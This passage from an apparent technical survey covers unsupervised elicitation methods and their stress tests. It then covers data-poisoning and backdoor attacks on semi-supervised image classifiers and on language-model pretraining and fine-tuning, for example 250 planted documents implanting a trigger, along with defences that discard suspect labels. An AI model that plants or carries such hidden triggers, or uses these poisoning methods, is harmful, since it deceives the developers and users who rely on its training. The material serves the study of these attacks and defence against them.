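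ICM finds only concepts that are prominent, or "salient", in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was arbitrarily defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. A company that defines spam by an unusual internal policy could have the same problem. Because ICM doesn't use the staff's labels, it would avoid their bias about newsletters but also miss the company's policy.

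The mistakes that remain in ICM's labels do less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models given the corrupted labels as examples in a prompt did clearly worse than models given ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. A large model can fit almost any set of labels, so a method needs some way to choose among them. Coherence optimization favours behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, which is the best available approximation to the source of the data. The guarantee therefore depends on how good that approximation is. If the pretrained model associates legitimate newsletters with spam, making its answers more coherent could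 strengthen the mistake.

### Three stress tests

Easy-to-hard training lies between these methods and ordinary supervision. The model trains on easy questions that people can label reliably, in the hope that it will apply the same concept to hard ones. The labels are reliable, but the easy questions are not a trusted set as defined earlier, because they come from a different source than the inputs the model will be judged on.

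Most tests of these methods have used tidy benchmarks. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built less convenient datasets and tested several methods on them, using Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The methods were contrast-consistent search, probes that follow the main direction of variation in the activations (PCA probes), a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers, and repeated prompting, in which the model labels examples, sees its labels in the next prompt and revises them. Earlier work had found repeated prompting about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute, so it serves as a stand-in for ICM, which they did not run.

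The first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. The 8B model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion was probably the easiest of the three for the model to notice.

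The prompt often failed to direct the methods to the right feature. Canavan and colleagues used statements from the LIAR dataset, which are labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a set of news comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

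The second challenge was unbalanced data. In safety work, most examples are harmless, and nobody knows in advance how many are harmful. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They measured how often a method ranks a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't learn from these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

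When every GSM8K training solution was wrong, contrast-consistent search and PCA probes did at least as well as on balanced data, but they did much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected the imbalance to hurt performance in both cases and call the first result surprising.

For the third challenge, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method should give the mathematics very high or very low truth scores and put the political claims in between. To check this, they computed

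relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all scores)

with both kinds of question weighted equally. If the scores for the two kinds have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same mean but the mathematics scores are spread twice as widely, it is 80%. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Someone who relied on the scores couldn't tell which answers the model actually knew.

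Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to use up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. They combined the probes' predictions by voting or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. The second was to train a single probe on both the easy labels and the contrast-consistent loss. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, so combining probes can help with a misleading feature, but neither remedy worked reliably across the challenges.

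The tests used probes and prompts without step-by-step reasoning, and did not cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Some of the data was artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and politics. Still, the failures matter because these methods are most useful where nobody has labels to check them against. A probe that detects political leaning would look as consistent as one that detects falsehood.

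### A model that starts out adversarial

All of these experiments began with a model that had no reason to give wrong answers. For models that do have such a reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda, whether the method of Wen and colleagues can "train away adversarial, misaligned initialization".

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with initial labels that were all wrong. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, accuracy fell only moderately, because ICM can revise early labels. But only those few labels were bad, and the model used to judge whether labels were consistent with each other was an ordinary pretrained one.

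Suppose instead that ICM computes its score with a model that classifies email well but has learned to treat everything from one fraudulent supplier as legitimate. Once a few of the supplier's emails are labeled "legitimate", the model may assign that label the highest probability for the others, and the labels don't contradict each other. Changing one of them to "spam" would then lower the score, so the search would tend to preserve the planted rule.

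The correct labels could instead score higher if thousands of correctly labelled emails from other senders led the model to apply its general concept of spam to the supplier too. Which set of labels scores higher would depend on how strongly the model has learned each rule, and a high score wouldn't show which rule the model had applied. AISI therefore also asks whether related Bayesian methods, such as belief propagation, could separate the aligned solutions from the misaligned ones.

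## What happens when the unlabelled data is poisoned?

Anyone who can email the company can add to its 490,000 unlabelled emails. The gains from clusters, second views and pseudo-labels all depended on those emails being genuine. An attacker who controls only unlabelled emails can't label them, but a semi-supervised learner guesses the missing labels itself, so an attacker who can steer its guesses doesn't need to supply labels.

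### How a label travels

Suppose a fraudster wants the filter to pass one particular fake invoice. Adding the fake invoice to the unlabelled mail achieves little by itself, because the model has already been trained on labelled spam and will probably classify it as spam. So the fraudster also sends a series of emails that change in small steps from a genuine invoice, which the company has labelled "legitimate", to the fake one.

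The model first learns from the label that the genuine invoice is legitimate. Consistency training then pushes it towards the same answer for the next, almost identical email in the series. Once the model's confidence passes the threshold, that email joins the training data as "legitimate" and influences how the model labels the email after it. If the process continues to the end of the chain, the model labels the fake invoice "legitimate" and trains on that label.

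Semi-supervised learning normally benefits when correct labels spread through a cluster and stop at the sparse region around it. The planted emails fill that region, forming a bridge that labels can cross. Earlier attacks on clustering algorithms used similar bridges to merge two clusters into one.

Carlini demonstrated the attack on images, using a chain of blends of two pictures. In one training run, the model learned the labelled image within about ten epochs. The blends closest to that image then changed class, followed by those further away, and the target began to change at epoch 80. In other runs, the label stopped spreading partway along the chain, sometimes after nine tenths of it, and the attack failed.

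### Fifty images in fifty thousand

Carlini's attacker chooses a test image and a wrong class for it. The attacker knows the training method and at least one labelled image, and can enlarge the unlabelled data by up to 1%. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (about 600,000 pictures of house numbers) and STL-10 (which has 100,000 unlabelled images). The table totals the successful attempts on these datasets for the three most accurate methods. Carlini did not test UDA, a close relative of FixMatch, on STL-10.

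| Planted share of the unlabelled data | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 of 24 | 10 of 16 | 20 of 24 |
| 0.2% | 17 of 24 | 12 of 16 | 23 of 24 |
| 0.5% | 20 of 24 | 14 of 16 | 24 of 24 |

On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images. The overall success rate of the poisoning was 67% at that share and 91% at 0.5%. For comparison, a leading clean-label attack on labelled data had to alter 1% of the training set to change how the model classified one image.

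Each combination of method, dataset and poisoned share was attempted only eight times, because a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a GPU. Carlini also trained 1,600 models with half of the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual epochs, and the attack worked on 51% of them. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker's chosen class was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% of the time for "horse". Some images were much easier to attack than others, and Carlini found no explanation.

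More accurate learning methods were easier to attack. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods, but rarely against four older ones, which reached at most about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. To check whether accuracy itself mattered, Carlini reduced the recent methods' accuracy to between 70% and 80% by training them for less time with a smaller network. Success rates again followed accuracy. A likely reason is that a method that learns more from unlabelled examples also learns more from planted ones. Carlini allows that the attack may work better on recent methods because it was designed with them in mind, but considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

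Extra labels, which also raise accuracy, often made the attack less successful because they left the model with less to infer. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% planted images, the attack on MixMatch succeeded in five of eight attempts with 40 labels, but only one of eight with 4,000. Against FixMatch, however, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels.

An attacker who knows none of the labelled images can still do harm. With 1% planted images, such attacks made the model assign the target the intended class in 24 of 48 attempts and another wrong class in the rest. Visual checks offer limited protection. A blend of two photographs looks odd, but Carlini also built chains with an image generator, which can produce more natural intermediate pictures. Nine of ten of those attempts succeeded with 1% planted images.

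### Finding the chain

Checking every unlabelled email would take about as much work as labelling it, so Carlini looked for ways to pick out a small number of suspicious emails automatically.

One defence looks for similarity among the planted images. Blends of two images lie on a straight line between them, and a search for three images on one line found the planted ones in under ten minutes. Grouping images by pixel distance and removing the largest group is a more general version, and it also stopped the attack. Both versions depend on how distance is measured, so small shifts or colour changes could hide the similarity. In a company's mail, removing the largest group of near-identical messages might also delete a genuine newsletter.

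The other defence watches how predictions change during training. If one example influences another, a change in the model's prediction for the first should lead to a similar change for the second an epoch later. For examples u and v, Carlini computed

‖(changes in u's predictions) − (changes in v's predictions one epoch later)‖²

A low value suggests that v follows u. Each example's score is the average of this value over the five examples most closely linked to it. Most genuine images respond a little to many others, but the planted images respond mainly to one another. In a typical run on CIFAR-10, genuine images scored about 0.02 on average, and every planted image scored below 0.0002.

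The scores separated planted from genuine images perfectly in every task where the attack had worked. Where it had failed, they still identified all the planted images but also flagged 0.1% of the genuine ones. The defender removes the flagged images and trains again, which doubles the training time.

The genuine images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other images, because the model's predictions for near-duplicates also change together. Business email contains many near-duplicates, so the method might flag far more genuine examples there. Carlini did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked, and expected that future attacks would probably defeat it.

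### Backdoors with correct pseudo-labels

A chain of poisoned examples changes the model's prediction for one input, whereas a backdoor planted through unlabelled data gives the attacker a trigger that works on many inputs. The backdoor can work even if the model labels every unlabelled example correctly during training.

Suppose the fraudster sends the company harmless emails that all contain the same string in the footer. The filter correctly labels them legitimate and trains on those labels. It may then learn to treat the string as an easy sign of a legitimate email, just as if the emails had arrived with labels, and let through a fake invoice that contains it. Some defences for labelled data drop suspect labels and have the model predict them again, but here the model predicted the labels in the first place, and they were correct.

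In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tested this kind of attack on images. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the list of classes, but not the network's design, the labelled data or the distribution of the training data. The attacker can add only unlabelled images, and adds ones from the target class with a faint repeating pattern across the whole picture.

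The planted images made up 0.2% of the training data in nearly every experiment, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. Across 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm, the trained models assigned between 50% and 97% of test images from other classes to the target class when the pattern was added, and more than 80% in 14 of the combinations. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%, perhaps because the pattern helped the model learn the target class.

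Shejwalkar and colleagues also tracked the pseudo-labels during training and found that FixMatch first learned to put the planted images in their correct class, and that the backdoor appeared later. Classes that the model recognised poorly were usually harder to target, which fits Carlini's finding about accuracy.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared FixMatch with ordinary supervised training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 500 images, 1% of the data, that had a visible trigger in the corners. When the images were otherwise unaltered, the backdoor worked on 73.7% of test images with FixMatch and 32.9% with supervised training. Moderate changes that made the content harder to recognise raised these figures to 93.6% and 82.6%.

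Stronger changes to the planted images made the attack on FixMatch fail, while the attack on supervised training kept becoming more successful. Supervised training uses a fixed label for each image, but FixMatch predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. If it can no longer recognise the content, it puts images with the same trigger into different classes, so the trigger no longer predicts the class. In successful attacks, the backdoor stayed weak for much of the training, then strengthened abruptly as FixMatch moved planted images from other classes into the target class.

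Connor and Emanuele's attack failed when they poisoned less than 0.6% of the data, while Shejwalkar and colleagues succeeded with 0.2%. The two groups used different triggers and training lengths, so neither figure is a safe level of contamination.

Semi-supervised training resists some older backdoor attacks because it distorts images heavily, which can destroy the trigger. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, a trigger of 4 × 4 pixels worked on only 1.4% of test images, while one of 8 × 8 pixels worked on 94.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that two existing attacks based on finely tuned image changes almost never succeeded. However, an attacker who knows about the distortions can choose a trigger that survives them.

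### Which defences worked?

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defences. Four change how the model trains or repair it afterwards, and none of these reliably removed the backdoor. The fifth, Strip, is meant to detect triggered images at classification time, and it failed in all but a few cases.

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) presents UPure, a defence for this setting. UPure converts each unlabelled image into a sum of coarse and fine patterns, adds random noise to the fine ones, and converts the result back. The noise disrupts the repeating trigger but leaves the main content mostly intact. UPure needs no extra clean data and does not have to identify the planted images, because it treats every unlabelled image the same way.

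The table shows how often the backdoor worked with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, according to the two groups. Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images. Fine-pruning first removes parts of the network that clean images don't activate. Attention distillation uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to retrain the original.

| Defence | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
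| None | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% | 3.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6% | 95.0% |
| Attention distillation | 64.0% | 3.3% |
| UPure | not tested | 0.0% |

Two groups got sharply conflicting results for fine-tuning, although they used the same kind of trigger. Their software and training settings differed, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, and testing for one is difficult when the trigger is unknown.

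UPure reduced the attack's success rate to below 2% in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor still worked on 29.6% of images. UPure usually lowered accuracy only slightly, for example by 1.8 percentage points for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, but with ReMixMatch on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.8%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a less visible existing trigger, with the same success. They did not test an attacker who knew about UPure and adapted the trigger to it. This is a serious gap, because UPure relies on the trigger being in the fine detail. It can't add noise to the coarse patterns as well, because the classifier needs them to recognise the image. The method is also specific to images, and a string in an email footer has no obvious equivalent of fine detail.

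### A few hundred documents

Language models first learn from a collection of text, mostly from the web, that is too large for anyone to review in full. During this pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The correct answer is the token that follows in the text, so there are no pseudo-labels. An attacker who writes a document therefore controls both the input and what the model learns to output, as under malicious noise.

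Earlier research usually measured such attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed in 2024 that 0.1% was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that far less poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 72 models in total, using three numbers of planted documents, several dataset sizes and three runs of each combination.

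At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable text is, in the model's output after the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

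Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the diluting effect of their larger datasets. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. When a single training step contained many planted examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that it must update its parameters on planted text a certain number of times.

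The same was true of fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The backdoored Llama model behaved normally without the trigger, even when a prompt contained a similar phrase. It also did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without planted data.

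The example of the invoice and the bank notice suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset. To mislead a learner about bank notices, an attacker had to match the number of genuine notices, and the invoices made no difference. If clean text never contains the trigger, the attacker has no genuine examples to match, however large the dataset is. By the same reasoning, a common phrase would be a poor trigger, because a larger dataset would contain more normal uses of it and the attacker would need more planted documents to outweigh them. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

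A random audit would probably miss the planted documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens would make up 260 million documents, and a random sample of one million would contain about one of the 250 planted ones. A reviewer would notice a page of gibberish, but a more carefully written document could look normal.

Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the language-switching backdoor gradually became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

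They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a helpful and safe assistant. Earlier evidence is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours. Making an agent take a harmful action only in a particular situation may require more planted examples. Models with more than 13 billion parameters may also behave differently.

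Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. But the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model.

### Damage that average error misses

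If 0.2% of a labelled dataset were malicious noise, empirical risk minimisation would guarantee an error of about 0.2% on clean data, given enough data and a set of candidate rules that includes a perfect one. A mail filter with a backdoor can still meet that guarantee, because the trigger does not have to appear in genuine mail.

If the target is a genuine input, Carlini's attack adds only one mistake to the clean error. Bounds based on expansion also hardly change under the attack. They depend on the shares of a class's inputs that the model gets wrong or labels differently from their neighbours, and a chain of poisoned examples that changes the answer for one email has little effect on those shares.

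Monitoring accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor in FixMatch either, since the poisoned model was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the clean one. A certificate would prove that no poisoning up to a stated size could have changed the prediction for a single email.

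## Does discarding suspect labels and retraining remove a planted behaviour?

An attacker who can add only unlabelled emails depends on how the filter labels them. Planting a backdoor is easier with access to the labelled data. Suppose a fraudster takes 500 ordinary spam messages, adds the same string to every footer and gets them into the company's 10,000 labelled emails as "legitimate". The string is the only thing that sets these emails apart from other spam, so the filter learns to associate it with the "legitimate" label.

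If the company dropped those 500 labels but kept the emails, the filter would predict the missing labels from what it had learned on the other 9,500 emails, and would mostly predict "spam". It would then train on hundreds of spam messages that contain the string, and so learn to ignore the string. Discarding a wrong label therefore removes the link between the trigger and the attacker's class while keeping the email useful for training.

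The company doesn't know which 500 labels to drop, and small-loss selection won't find them because a network fits a constant trigger early. Three defences for image classifiers get around this problem in different ways. In each, the defender controls the training but doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's class or the number of planted images. Each ends with semi-supervised training in which the labels of some images are hidden. Below, attack success means the share of test images from other classes, carrying the trigger, that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

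### Learning features without labels

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layers use these to choose a class. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined the features of poisoned images. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster in feature space. After training on the same images without labels, they lay among images of their true class. There were no labels to reinforce detection of the trigger, and the heavy distortions used in this training had damaged the trigger.

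Decoupled training builds on this observation in three stages:

1. It removes all the labels and trains the main part of the network by self-supervised pretraining, as C2D does.
2. It freezes those features and trains only the last layers, on all the labels. A dog with a trigger and the label "cat" still has the features of a dog, so its label fits badly and its loss is high. The half of the dataset with the lowest losses keeps its labels.
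3. It hides the other labels and trains the whole network with MixMatch, the semi-supervised method inside DivideMix.

The defence discards half of the labels, most of them correct, so that few planted labels remain. It doesn't identify exactly which images are poisoned, and it needs no images known to be clean. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by a small BadNets patch, it lowered attack success from 100% to 1.0% and accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%.

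Almost all of the protection comes from the first stage, which learns features without labels. When Huang and colleagues used features from ordinary supervised training instead and left the other stages unchanged, all four attacks they tried still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The poisoned images had low losses, so they kept their labels while clean images lost theirs. Features learned without labels cut the patch attack's success rate to 5.2% even when every planted label stayed in place, but accuracy was only 82.3%. Hiding suspect labels and retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced attack success further.

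Training without labels is slow. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured the time decoupled training took in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. It took 12.7 hours on CIFAR-10, about two thirds of it in the first stage, and 62 hours on 30 classes from ImageNet.

### Starting from a hundred clean images

Gao and colleagues' own defence replaces the slow first stage with a trusted set of ten clean images per class. It keeps the labels in a "clean" pool, removes them from a "polluted" pool, and trains on both with MixMatch. Because the model starts from correct labels and hasn't trained on the planted ones, a planted label has a high loss.

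The clean pool grows in three steps:

1. For the first 60 epochs it holds the 100 trusted images plus a slowly growing number of others. Every five epochs, the method adds room for ten more images per class and fills it with those that have the lowest losses.
2. For the next 30 epochs it holds the half of the dataset with the lowest losses, whatever their class. A quota for each class could force the pool to accept poisoned images when they outnumber the clean ones under the attacker's label.
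3. For the last 30 epochs the method looks for clean images that are merely hard to classify, since these also have high losses. It makes a copy of the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels, and checks how far each loss has dropped. The trigger is easy to learn, so losses on poisoned images collapse, while losses on hard clean images fall slowly. The half of the dataset with the smallest drops forms the clean pool, and the method discards the copy.

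Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 99.4% to 1.1%, and accuracy from 94.2% to 93.3%. Training took 2.8 hours. Without the last step, accuracy reached only about 80% in tests with heavier poisoning.

The method needs a small set of trusted images. With one per class instead of ten, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded 99% of the time. The trusted images can come from a different source than the training data. When Gao and colleagues used 100 ImageNet pictures and a short extra round of pretraining, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 4%.

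### A detector that is meant to be poisoned

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train one network to learn the trigger as thoroughly as possible. They then use it to detect poisoned images and select data for a second network, which the defender keeps. The method needs no clean images.

The detector trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. By then it already classifies many poisoned images with great confidence but hesitates over clean ones. The method measures hesitation by entropy,

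−Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the detector gives to class k. For an email filter, a 99% chance of "legitimate" has an entropy of 0.06, and a 60% chance has 0.67. Images with low entropy are suspects. From then on, the detector trains only on suspects, which makes it better at recognising the trigger and keeps it poor at everything else. After three epochs on CIFAR-10, the threshold reaches its final value. Zhu and colleagues also offer an automatic version that sets it with a mixture of two bell curves, much as DivideMix splits losses.

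The second network trains on the remaining images for 100 epochs. To weaken any triggers the detector missed, the method finds the region of each image that most strongly activates the network and blends it with the same region of another image. For the last 100 epochs, the method adds the suspect images back without their labels, and the second network predicts new ones.

If that network has partly learned the backdoor, it may predict the attacker's class again. The method therefore subtracts the detector's probabilities from the network's prediction. If the network labels a triggered dog "cat" and the detector gives "cat" a probability of 98%, that label has a weight of only 0.02 in training. For a clean dog, the detector is usually wrong, so most of the weight on "dog" remains. The method applies the same subtraction to the labels of images that passed the filter.

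The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent, as Zhu and colleagues added these steps one by one. They poisoned 10% of the images.

| Training | Small patch (BadNets) | Faint overlay (Blend) | Slight warping (WaNet) | Different trigger per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Suspects removed | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Blending added | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 |
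| Suspects returned without labels | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| Detector's probabilities subtracted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Discarding the suspect images hardly weakened the warping attack, because the filter had missed enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor. Returning the suspect images to training without their labels helped a great deal, probably because the network then trained on warped images with their true classes. However, the same step made the patch attack slightly more successful. Zhu and colleagues attribute such increases to poisoned images that a network that was not fully clean relabelled as the attacker's class.

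The next table compares the three defences on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the value without the defence, then with it. The results come from separate experiments, with 5% of images poisoned in the first two and 10% in the third.

| Defence | Clean images needed | Accuracy, patch | Success, patch | Accuracy, warping | Success, warping | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled training | None | 94.9 → 92.4 | 100 → 1.0 | 94.3 → 91.2 | 98.6 → 0.4 | 12.7 hours |
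| Adaptive splitting | 100 | 94.9 → 93.4 | 100 → 1.2 | 93.6 → 93.1 | 99.9 → 1.7 | 2.8 hours |
| Poisoned detector | None | 94.4 → 94.0 | 100 → 0.6 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 95.8 → 0.5 | Not reported |

Results look less consistent when other groups rerun a defence. After decoupled training, the attack with a different trigger for each image succeeded 17.6% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 100% of the time in Gao and colleagues'. For the faint overlay on ImageNet pictures, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.2%, while Gao and colleagues got 100% on their own selection of classes. Gao and colleagues suspect the second stage of decoupled training, which trains the last layers on every planted label for ten epochs and can reintroduce the backdoor.

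### If 1% of the planted examples slip through

No filter is perfect, so some planted labels will stay in the pool the defender believes is clean. If 5% of a 50,000-image dataset is poisoned, 2,500 images have planted labels. A filter that misses 1% of them leaves 25, which is one image in a thousand if the supposedly clean pool holds 25,000.

For the attack with a different trigger per image, Gao and colleagues found that leakage during training peaked at 1.1% with adaptive splitting, where the attack then succeeded 1.3% of the time, and at 9.2% with decoupled training, where it succeeded 100% of the time. They don't say what the leakage percentages are shares of. The two peaks would be about 28 and 230 images if they are shares of the 2,500 poisoned images, or 275 and 2,300 if they are shares of the clean pool. Either way, a leak of 25 images is no larger than the peak with adaptive splitting,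 where the attack rarely succeeded.

Twenty-five images is also fewer than other successful attacks have used. Shejwalkar and colleagues planted a backdoor with 100 unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents in pretraining. But neither figure is a minimum for labelled images, and the experiments differ in data, trigger and training method. A rate of one image in a thousand is not reassuring either if the number of planted examples matters more than their share, as it did in pretraining.

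When poisoned images enter the training pool can matter more than either. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting poisoned images among the 100 trusted ones. All four attacks failed with three poisoned images, but with four, the overlay attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and a clean-label attack 98.9%. The trusted images stay in the pool throughout the first 60 epochs, when the pool is small and other images are added based on the model's losses. A few poisoned images can therefore cause many more to be added. Twenty-five planted images may do far more damage if they enter a pool of 200 than if they enter a pool of 25,000.

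The other 2,475 poisoned images stay in training without their labels, and their effect depends on the labels the model predicts for them. If those labels match the images' content, they provide 99 examples against the backdoor for every one in favour of it, so the 25 that kept their labels should do less harm than 25 planted images in an otherwise clean dataset. But if the model has already partly learned the backdoor from those 25, it may give the attacker's label to some of the 2,475, which would strengthen the backdoor.

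The planted images that get past the filter aren't a random sample. When a method keeps labels with small losses, the planted images most likely to pass are those that resemble the attacker's class, such as a cat-like dog labelled "cat". Such an image is weaker evidence that the trigger predicts the class, because the label partly fits without it.

An attacker can respond by planting more poisoned images. At a constant leak rate of 1%, each wrong label that reaches the clean pool takes a hundred of them. Getting 100 wrong labels in therefore takes 10,000 poisoned images, a fifth of the dataset, and getting 250 in takes half of it. The leak rate may change as the attacker plants more, but the defences still worked under heavy poisoning in their designers' tests. Adaptive splitting kept the success rates of three attacks below 2% with a fifth of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The poisoned detector often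 did better with more poison, because it had more examples of the trigger to learn from.

### Planted examples with correct labels

Discarding labels works by letting the model replace a wrong label with the right one. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are already correct. The filter would predict the same label again, just as it predicted the correct label for the harmless unlabelled emails with a planted footer, and it would still associate the trigger with that label.

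Decoupled training has a related weakness. A picture of a cat with a trigger has the features of a cat, so the label "cat" gives a low loss and tends to be kept. Huang and colleagues still reduced the success of a clean-label attack from 99.3% to 0.01%, though accuracy fell by about five percentage points. This was probably because the features learned in the first stage did not capture the trigger, so training on the labels could do little to link it to a class. That protection depends on the distortions used during training destroying the trigger, and Shejwalkar and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose a trigger that survives similar distortions.

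Other experiments support this doubt. Zhu and colleagues tested decoupled training against two versions of the same clean-label attack, which still succeeded 91.1% and 14.9% of the time. They poisoned 10% of the data, while Huang and colleagues poisoned 2.5%, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Another clean-label attack, which adds faint stripes to ImageNet pictures, still worked 98.5% of the time after decoupled training.

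Zhu and colleagues' defence kept the attack success rate at or below about 1% against all of these attacks. Its detector flags examples that are easy to learn, whether or not their labels are wrong. The subtraction step then reduces the weight of the labels on those examples even when they are correct, which plain relabelling can't do. If a cat image containing the trigger is labelled "cat" and the detector gives "cat" a probability of 98%, the label keeps a weight of only 0.02. The defence would fail against a clean-label trigger that the detector learned no faster than ordinary content.

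### Attackers who know the defence

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how decoupled training works, has the whole clean dataset, and can use a trigger that covers the entire image. The attacker trains a network without labels, then adjusts the trigger until poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's features, which the defence is supposed to prevent. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with decoupled training. The defender's network starts from different random weights, so a trigger tuned to the attacker's network probably loses most of its effect.

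Gao and colleagues designed two attacks on adaptive splitting. One tunes the trigger so that a model's losses on poisoned images fall no faster than on clean ones, which is meant to mislead the defence's final step. The other gives poisoned images features similar to those of the attacker's class, so that the model predicts the wrong label for them. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence and at most 1.5% of the time against adaptive splitting.

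They also tried the attack on losses, which was built for another defence, against decoupled training, which had withstood the attack its own designers built. The attack on losses failed when the trigger changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, but succeeded 99.9% of the time at 32 levels.

The favourable results for adaptive splitting also come from its designers. The attackers in their tests tune a trigger on a stand-in model and hope it works on the defended model too. A more determined attacker could simulate the whole defence many times, with different random weights, and keep only a trigger that worked in most of the runs. Zhu and colleagues tested their defence only against existing attacks, none of them adapted to it.

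### A backdoor or a useful feature?

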